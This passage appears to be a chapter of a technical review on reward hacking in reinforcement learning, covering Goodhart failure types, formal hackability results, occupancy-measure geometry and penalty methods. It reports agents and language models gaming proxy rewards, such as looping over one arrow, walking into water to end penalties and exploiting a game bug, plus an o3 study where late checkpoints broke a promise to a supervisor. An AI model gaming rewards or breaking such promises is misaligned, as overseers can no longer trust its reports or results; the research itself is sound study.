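Regressional failure is the mildest type. Suppose the measure is the goal plus random noise, and the goal and the noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. Attempts that measure 4 then average only 2 on the goal. A higher measurement still predicts a better attempt, so this type of failure cannot explain a vehicle that stops docking altogether. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest type to overcome, because a designer can correct the estimate for the noise.

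Extremal failure best describes how the docking reward goes wrong. When attempts end in either a crash or a docking, more safe steps usually mean that the vehicle avoided an early crash. This relationship need not hold for attempts that run until the time limit, which earn the highest total rewards.

Rewards for a style of driving are closer to causal failure, since a car can stay near the lane centre without getting anywhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a comparable example in which long answers tend to be better because they contain more information, but training on length produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the measure, such as a teacher changing students' grades, as causal failure. The robot arm did much the same when it flipped over a Lego brick to raise its bottom face.

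Adversarial failure usually involves an agent with its own goals, but Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the incentive itself creates the problem. In their example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, designers give a reinforcement learner an incentive, and it finds a source of reward they had not considered.

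### When no improvement in the proxy can do harm

Correlation is a loose standard for a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a much stricter one. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

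In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward as long as the robot chooses a fixed set of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse.

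Even the safer proxy can rank robots in the wrong order when their behaviour is random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten earns, on average, 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if random policies are allowed and the true reward is not constant, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return.

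If the proxy and true rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. The argument is simplest for a controller that can toss a weighted coin before each attempt to choose between these two policies. Suppose another policy π has the same proxy return as a coin that picks the best policy 40% of the time, but the same true return as a coin that picks it 60% of the time. A coin that picks it 50% of the time then has a higher proxy return than π but a lower true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have equal percentages for every policy, which means that both rewards rank the policies the same way. A separate proof covers policies that use only the current state.

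Potential-based shaping meets this standard when it is added to the true reward, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the docking step reward does not meet it. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy. An unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists for a finite list of sufficiently different policies, but ordinary training does not choose from such a list.

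The definition is strict enough to include harmless cases. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policy it misranks is a brilliant one that the learner would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain when training on an imperfect proxy starts to do harm. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

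The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies without randomness. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and policies further along that direction have higher returns. Once any parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies are removed from both rewards, the angle between their directions measures how much the proxy and the true reward disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

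A two-dimensional version of the docking task can be drawn as a triangle. The policy that always crashes is at (0, 0), the one that always hovers is at (4, 0), and the one that always docks is at (0, 2). Other points in the triangle are mixtures of these policies. The proxy return is x + y and the true return is y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training begins at (0.5, 0.25) and moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

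| Point | Crashes | Hovers | Docks | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.25) | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Edge of the triangle (1.5, 1.25) | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training (4, 0) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 |

The proxy return and the true return both rise until the vehicle no longer crashes. After that, the proxy return can only rise if the vehicle hovers more, and the vehicle ends up docking less often than it did at the start.

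If training starts inside the polytope and the angle is below 90 degrees, the true return always improves at first. Training changes direction each time it reaches a new face of the polytope, and the true return may then begin to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle is small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested proxy rewards at a range of angles from the true reward in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased, so the failure is common in these environments but far from universal.

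### Stopping before the true return falls

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers know that the angle is at most θ. They should stop at the first policy whose next update satisfies

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the triangle, the proxy vector (1, 1) has length 1.41 and sin(45°) is 0.71, so the threshold is their product, 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but by only 0.45 along it. Because 0.45 is below the threshold, the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is 1.25. This is the highest true return on the path, but always docking would have returned 2.

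If the designers were sure that the angle was below about 18 degrees, the rule would let training continue to the hovering corner. That would be correct, because any true reward that close to the proxy would also rank hovering above docking. If they assumed 10 degrees when the angle was really 45, the rule would offer no protection.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It gives up this much because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even if most would still rise. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. A designer of a large system would also have to estimate the occupancy measure from trial runs, which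 can take a lot of resources and give imprecise results.

### Larger agents and sudden changes

In an earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the strength of the learner. They wrote nine imperfect proxies for four simulated environments, trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and measured the true reward separately.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
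|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp instead.

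Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and another is stopped on the ramp, waiting to merge. If it merges and all 21 cars then travel at 28, the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. The proxy, average speed, is higher when the car stays on the ramp, even though its passenger never arrives.

In the pandemic simulation, the agent adjusted social distancing rules. The proxy included public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals filled. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers expected people to resent strict rules when there were few visible signs of infection.

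Insulin dosing changed gradually. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many people would consider the health measure the better goal, so this result depends on whose objective counts as the true one.

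More training could have the same effect as a larger network. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The other Riverraid proxy is a counterexample. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the score rose together. A proxy that looks wrong can work if the behaviour it encourages also leads to the goal. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so they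 collected the survival reward without flying.

The correlation between proxy and true reward was usually positive even where the true reward had fallen. It was lower after training than before, but still high in most cases. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that further training is safe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more extreme version of the pattern for rewards that depend only on outcomes. Under their assumptions, an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed, imperfect proxy does far worse than one that acts at random, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Acting at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could do little damage. They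 also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. This matches the rise and fall in the triangle, although there the designers limit training instead of capability.

### Keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as typical human driving, and pick a reward that tracks the goal there. The paper calls this behaviour the *base policy* and requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

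This definition counts fewer cases than that of Skalse and colleagues. A trained policy that is mediocre but still better than the base policy has not hacked the reward. The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize the learner for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy:

maximize J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the old one. It equals the average ratio of new to old frequency for each state and action, taken over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

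The 1,000 docking attempts can serve as the base policy if each outcome counts as one action in a one-step task. Hovering has a frequency of 0.001, so χ² is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999 for a policy that always hovers. It is about 1 for a policy that always docks. With σ = 4.98 and r = 0.80, λ is about 2.97. After the penalty, always hovering scores 100 − 94 = 6 and always docking scores 10 − 3 = 7. The best mixture docks in about nine attempts out of ten, so the penalty stops the vehicle from always hovering but does not eliminate hovering.

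Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. This penalty grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so it would be 6.9 for always hovering and 0.7 for always docking. It also doesn't measure the effects of the actions. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step changed the action probabilities very little but eventually took blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

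Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. For insulin they reversed the roles, making health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. They also used a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows the median true reward, and higher is better.

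| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy in every environment. With the χ² penalty, agents gained about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the weight from an estimate of r.

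The method also depends on a base policy that sometimes finishes the task. If the base policy docks the vehicle only once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always docks has a χ² of 9,999, so the penalty discourages docking as strongly as it would discourage an equally rare form of hacking. If the base policy never docks, the guarantee does not cover docking.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the least favourable true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. They report that this gives better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Designers can also correct the proxy itself, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

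### Language models in small grids

Language models begin training with far more knowledge than the controllers in these experiments, but they can fall into the same loops. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. In some of these environments, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

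The Boat Race environment rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track. With no training on the task and no description of the goal, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps, still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told.

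Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, models of every size collected reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

The researchers attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the loop before they had sampled a full lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and received an observed reward of only 24. The observed reward therefore barely differs between a lap and a loop, so better exploration might not have been enough to prevent the looping.

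In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, still showed a gap, with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Step-by-step credit for actions, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves did not solve the problem. A bonus for more random outputs did not help either, and a larger bonus made the models incoherent.

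Training worked well in an environment where the observed reward matched the goal and the layout changed between training and testing. But on an island surrounded by water, where the reward also matched the goal, the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and stopped the penalty of 1 per step.

### Models that follow the grader

The docking vehicle hovers because hovering earned reward in the past. A language model may also form beliefs about its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and act on those beliefs in new situations. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) describes its models as unlikely to manipulate a proxy deliberately, because they were not capable enough, but warns that later models might do so.

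*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult software tests out of habit without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward.

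To measure a model's tendency to side with its grader, the researchers train two copies of the model on invented documents, each on a different set. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code while users or developers prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy favours the style its own grader rewards, the difference between their code shows how strong the tendency is. Using two opposite sets rules out the possibility that the documents merely drew attention to one style.

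The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), reports that the trend was stronger in some coding tests than in others.

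Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was both the least and the most honest in the table, depending on what it believed about the grader. These figures describe unfinished versions without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. They still show how a reward for completion can lead a model to break a rule, even when it believes that its developers want honesty.

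Designers usually correct a proxy by adding training tasks where the proxy and the goal diverge. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences also gets full reward on the new tasks.

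## Step-by-step guidance compared with rewards for completion alone

Designers could avoid many mismatches between a proxy and the goal by rewarding only completion, but the controller would then lose the frequent feedback that makes shaping attractive. Several research groups have trained controllers on the same task with both kinds of reward, so we can compare the drawbacks of each.

### A penalty for every step until the goal

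One of the simplest such rewards is −1 for every step until the controller reaches the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this a *minimum-time* task. In the docking task, the total reward would be −20 for docking at step 20 and −200 for docking at step 200. Designers don't have to choose a completion bonus, so they can't set it too low, and prompt docking scores higher than last-minute docking even without discounting.

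A controller cannot escape these penalties by failing early, because Vasan and colleagues end an episode only at the goal. When a robot arm runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position, subtract a penalty for the time the reset takes, and continue the episode. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of 3 × (−120) − 25 = −385. If designers treated a crash the same way, a vehicle that crashed at step 5 would lose 25 and still have to dock. But this reward depends only on completion and time, so designers who care about damage would need to add a penalty for it.

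### Three rewards for one reaching task

Vasan and colleagues compared three rewards on a simulated arm with two joints, which had to move its fingertip to a randomly placed target.

| Reward | Each step outside the target | Each step inside the target | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding (dense) | Minus the distance to the target | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact (sparse) | 0 | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
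| Minimum-time (sparse) | −1 | −1 until the fingertip is almost at rest | When the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

They trained 30 policies with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Policies learned fastest with the guiding reward and almost as fast with the contact reward. Policies trained with the minimum-time reward learned more slowly, and their progress varied more.

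The finished policies ranked differently. Those trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer, although their training episodes had ended on arrival. When scored on the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

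On the hard version, policies trained on the guiding reward earned less of that reward than policies trained on a different one, so training had not found the best policy for it. The guiding reward therefore did not have the same flaw as the boat-racing score.

Sparseness alone does not explain the result either, because the contact reward is also sparse and its policies did only as well as the guiding-reward policies, or slightly better. Episodes also ended differently on the minimum-time task. An arm that arrives early in a 1,000-step episode holds still for the remaining steps, while an arm on the minimum-time task starts a new attempt. This extra practice at reaching may explain part of the advantage, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the reward.

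### Slower learning with the same final result

If a dense reward matches the task well, dropping it may help little. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to align crystals for experiments. The agent receives the pattern of spots that a crystal makes when it scatters X-rays, and turns the crystal until one of its symmetry axes is within five degrees of the beam.

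Their dense reward at step t is

100 × (previous angle to the target − new angle) / (starting angle × √t)

The agent also receives 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. The sparse alternative gives −1 per step and 100 at the target. In simulations averaged over five runs, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end of training.

The dense reward offers little for moving back and forth. Suppose the agent starts 40 degrees from the target and turns the crystal 10 degrees at a time. Turning it straight to the target earns about 70 for progress and 100 for arriving. Alternately turning it 10 degrees towards the target and 10 degrees back for 50 steps earns only about 13, because each loss nearly cancels the gain before it. Both rewards therefore favour a quick alignment, which probably explains why they led to the same final performance.

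### How often an untrained policy reaches the goal

A controller that receives a reward of −1 at every step has no successful attempt to learn from until it first reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, which moves at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. In simulated reaching tasks and a ball-in-cup catching task, learning tended to be better when the untrained policy reached the goal more often.

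They consider reaching the goal ten times in 20,000 steps enough. Their learner stores its last 100,000 steps and draws 256 of them at random for each update. At ten per 20,000, about 50 of the stored steps reach the goal, so roughly one update in eight includes one of them.

The untrained docking vehicle falls short of this threshold. It can make 100 full-length attempts in 20,000 steps. With a success rate of one in 10,000, it would average 0.01 dockings, a thousandth of what the rule requires.

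Designers can raise the number of hits by changing the time limit. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the goal, but it may spend that time stuck in an unhelpful position. One robot arm averaged about 13 hits with limits of 3 and 6 seconds, but about 8 with a limit of 30 seconds. Changing the limit is safe in a minimum-time task because an episode still ends only at the goal, but in the docking task with step rewards, a longer limit makes hovering more rewarding.

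Vasan and colleagues used the threshold to prepare tasks for four physical robots, which learned from camera images without any earlier training.

| Robot | Goal | Hits in 20,000 untrained steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create (wheeled robot) | Drive up to a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| UR5 (industrial arm) | Move the fingertip to a red shape on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 |
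| Franka (arm with seven joints) | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | About 13 | 60,000 |
| Vector (small mobile robot) | Drive up to its charger | 11 | 160,000 |

The robots learned all four tasks, with five training runs on each. Three needed at most about 75 minutes of experience, while Vector, which acts only ten times per second, needed about 4.4 hours. These times exclude resets and battery charging. The researchers chose time limits that met the threshold, so the robot tests do not show what happens below it.

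On the two arms, they also compared the minimum-time reward with a guiding reward based on how much of the camera image the target filled and how well centred it was. The minimum-time policies again stayed on the target longer, but they were only marginally faster, whereas their advantage in simulation had been large.

### When almost every attempt fails

The same completion reward can work on one puzzle and fail on another. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles by showing the solution frame by frame. In Maze, the model must draw a path to the exit. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured dots with non-crossing paths that fill the grid.

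The model first learned by imitating correct solutions. The researchers then trained it with a reinforcement-learning method that generates 16 videos for each puzzle and compares each video's reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 failures, because every reward equals the average.

| Puzzles solved | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for success only | Reward with partial credit |
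|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

On Maze, the success-only reward worked as well as partial credit. They differed by seven puzzles out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. On FlowFree, 1,000 training steps with the success-only reward achieved almost nothing.

The initial success rates help explain the contrast. If every FlowFree video had a 2.4% chance of success, about 68% of groups would contain no successes. The true share is probably higher, because successes are likely to cluster on the easiest puzzles. By the same calculation, nearly every group would contain both successes and failures at Maze's initial success rate.

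FlowFree's partial credit gives a video up to 0.35 for leaving the original dots in place, 0.30 for keeping each colour connected, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between the dots. A video that changes nothing still earns at least 0.35, but only a solved puzzle earns the full 1. The model receives the score once per video, so it cannot raise its score by stalling.

Even with partial credit, the trained model failed to solve more than nine in ten FlowFree puzzles. Training with partial credit also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Zhu and colleagues removed that penalty, training could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic checker.

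### Partial credit for activity

Partial credit can keep training going without bringing the controller closer to its goal. Verma (2026) describes such a failure in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The model had to fix them by running commands in a sealed environment.

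In the first version, the model received a reward of 1 if the software passed its tests and 0 otherwise. Almost every attempt scored zero. Within 30 training steps, the model's outputs had lost nearly all their variety and shrunk to about four tokens (short pieces of text).

Verma then made five more versions. The second added two measures against this kind of collapse, and training did not collapse again. The fourth added partial credit and changed how the algorithm averaged its updates, which produced the first stable reward signal. The sixth ran for 146 steps without collapsing but did not learn to fix more bugs. Its average reward was about 0.18, down from 0.20 at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

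The partial credit rewarded actions such as editing files, running commands and producing code changes, all of which a model can do without repairing anything. FlowFree's partial credit also rewarded unfinished work, but for properties that a solved puzzle must have. Verma concludes that partial credit solved the problem of identical scores but encouraged activity instead of repair.

Verma also blames the model's size, the small number of problems and the use of a single final reward for about ten rounds of commands. The versions differed in algorithm as well as reward, so it is impossible to tell from this account how much of the failure came from the reward. Better partial credit might still have failed if the model could rarely produce a working fix.

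### Separating the objective from the training method

Designers can also guide a controller with a planned path. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of flying a racing drone through a series of gates. One planned a fast trajectory and then tracked it as closely as possible. The other used reinforcement learning to train a neural network directly on the racing task. The learned controller performed better, particularly when the drone met effects missing from its model.

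The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning's advantage came from having a better objective rather than from better optimization. A tracking controller tries to return to the planned path after a disturbance, even if another route to the next gate would now be faster. The learned controller had no planned path, so it was free to take the faster route. Some of its robustness also came from training it with random variations in the drone's behaviour.

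This result favours rewarding the task itself over rewarding closeness to a plan. The learned controller received a dense reward for progress towards the next gate, so the result is not evidence for sparse rewards.

Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, varied the objective and the training method separately. They wrote each task in temporal logic and scored each whole attempt by how close it came to satisfying the formula. For "always", the score uses the smallest safety margin during the attempt, and for "eventually", it uses the closest approach to success. Even a failed attempt gets a graded score, as with the reach-avoid score. A differentiable simulator then computes how each action affected the score, and training improves 64 policies together while keeping them different from one another.

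The researchers compared this method with three standard algorithms: PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. These algorithms trained on dense rewards for progress, plus completion bonuses and safety penalties. A coding assistant helped design these rewards over repeated rounds. The table shows the average success rate over six training runs.

| Task | Whole-attempt score | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
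|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: wait in one area, enter a second, return home | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Drone: go to the area shown by a brief cue | 71.9% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 74.3% |
| Drone: hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drone: remove two of five pillars without upsetting the load | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Arm: go to the area shown by a brief cue | 99.98% | 83.3% | 25.0% | 96.7% |
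| Arm: hit a ball into a target | 35.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0.3% |

The zeros are failures of dense rewards, since none of the standard algorithms was trained with rewards for completion alone. These algorithms did best on the two cue tasks, which mostly require reaching one place in time, so getting closer usually helps. In the waiting task, the drone must stay in the first area for 0.6 seconds before entering the second, so moving towards the second area too soon breaks the rule.

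The researchers then changed one part of their method at a time.

| Drone task | Full method | Dense reward instead of the score | One policy instead of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, enter, return | 87.7% | 45.2% | 0% |
| Follow the cue | 71.9% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| Hit the ball | 11.3% | 0% | 4.0% |

On the waiting task, a dense reward produced 45% success with the new training method but almost none with the standard algorithms, so the reward only partly explains why those algorithms did poorly. The new score also failed completely when the researchers trained a single policy. The objective mattered more on the ball-hitting task, where the dense reward failed even with the new method.

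The method needs a simulator accurate enough for its calculations to be useful. The researchers trained new policies for tests on a physical drone. The drone followed the cue in 37 of 60 attempts, but sent the ball into the target in only 2 of 60, and crashed after one of those hits.

### Switching from dense to sparse rewards

Some designers use a dense reward to help the agent find the goal, then switch to a sparse one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block. The arm located the block with a single camera, and its position estimates were off by about 1.4 cm on average.

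These errors affected the dense reward, which depended on the distance between the gripper and the block. At a true distance of 5 cm, the arm should earn about 0.54 per step, but it earns only about 0.44 if it estimates the distance as 6.4 cm. The sparse reward avoided this error because it depended on whether the arm had touched, grasped or lifted the block. The arm earned something at each of these three stages, so the sparse reward was not a reward for completion alone.

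| Training reward | Successful lifts |
|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 60% |
| Dense throughout | 65% |
| Dense, then sparse | 99% |
| Dense, with exact positions | About 99% |

The last row suggests that the measurement errors, rather than the density of the reward, limited the arm's performance. Switching to a sparse reward is therefore most useful when designers can recognise success more reliably than they can measure progress.

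In an easier task, where the arm only had to reach for the block, Luo and colleagues turned the camera by 10 degrees without retraining the network that estimated positions. The success rate with the sparse reward alone fell from 95% to 33%, while the arm trained with the switch still succeeded every time. All these results come from three training runs per condition.

The timing of the switch matters because the sparse reward needs successes to reinforce. If the arm had learned to hover beside the block under a dense reward, it would later have had almost no successes for the sparse reward to reinforce.

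### Step rewards learned from successful attempts

A program can also learn step rewards from the controller's own successes and failures, so that designers do not have to guess what progress looks like. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell whether a state and action came from a successful attempt or a failed one. If f is the probability it gives to success, the controller receives

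reward = 1 on completion (0 otherwise) + λ × log(f / (1 − f))

λ sets the weight of the learned part, and the program keeps the logarithm within fixed limits. If the classifier puts the probability that an approach to the port came from a successful attempt at 80%, the logarithm is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and at 20% it is about −1.39.

The classifier keeps learning during training. If a vehicle began to hover beside the port until time ran out, those attempts would be added to the classifier's examples of failure, and it would tend to lower the reward for hovering there.

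Tsao and colleagues' guarantee is narrower than the one for potential-based shaping. They prove that maximizing their reward also maximizes the chance of success if each action in a given state always has the same result. A controller that has succeeded from some state and action can then do so again. Where chance affects the result, a reckless approach that succeeded by luck could look like progress. The proof also uses exact counts of past states and actions at each step, while the experiments used a neural network classifier.

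In simulation, the researchers started with a large pretrained robot model that succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts on four tasks. With the learned rewards, it needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success as it did with the completion reward alone. They also trained a physical arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. With the learned rewards, its success rate passed 80% on all three tasks, while the completion reward alone brought no improvement on the first two.

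Failed attempts were important training data. The controller learned more slowly when the researchers replaced some of them with successful attempts that the classifier still treated as failures.

All these experiments began with a pretrained policy or, in one set of simulated tasks, with 200 successful demonstrations. In the tests with demonstrations, an older method that learns to imitate them without a completion reward did equally well. A vehicle that had never docked and had no demonstrations would give the classifier no successes to learn from.

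## Finding the mismatch before deployment

If a reward favours hovering, the return climbs during training while the number of dockings stays near zero. Designers will notice this only if they log the two separately and apply the completion criterion to every attempt, regardless of its reward.

Wang and colleagues automated this comparison. Their program flags a reward function when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. It also flags shaping as possibly too weak when the average reward is below 0.1 and fewer than 10% of attempts succeed.

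High reward with few completions can mean that the reward is badly designed or that training is unfinished. In the docking task with a bonus of 60, a vehicle that hovers until step 200 earns 100, and a half-trained vehicle that flies safely for 40 steps and then crashes earns 20. Neither vehicle docks, and Wang and colleagues' rule would flag both. The designers can tell them apart because prompt docking earns 70. The first vehicle has found a behavior that earns more than that, while the second has not finished learning.

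The task may also be impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, checked 500 websites that a language model had generated for training web-browsing agents. An agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks, because of faults such as missing buttons and broken links. Automatic checking and repair raised the share to 94.8%.

### Using the warnings to rewrite a reward

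Wang and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the model's reward functions gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

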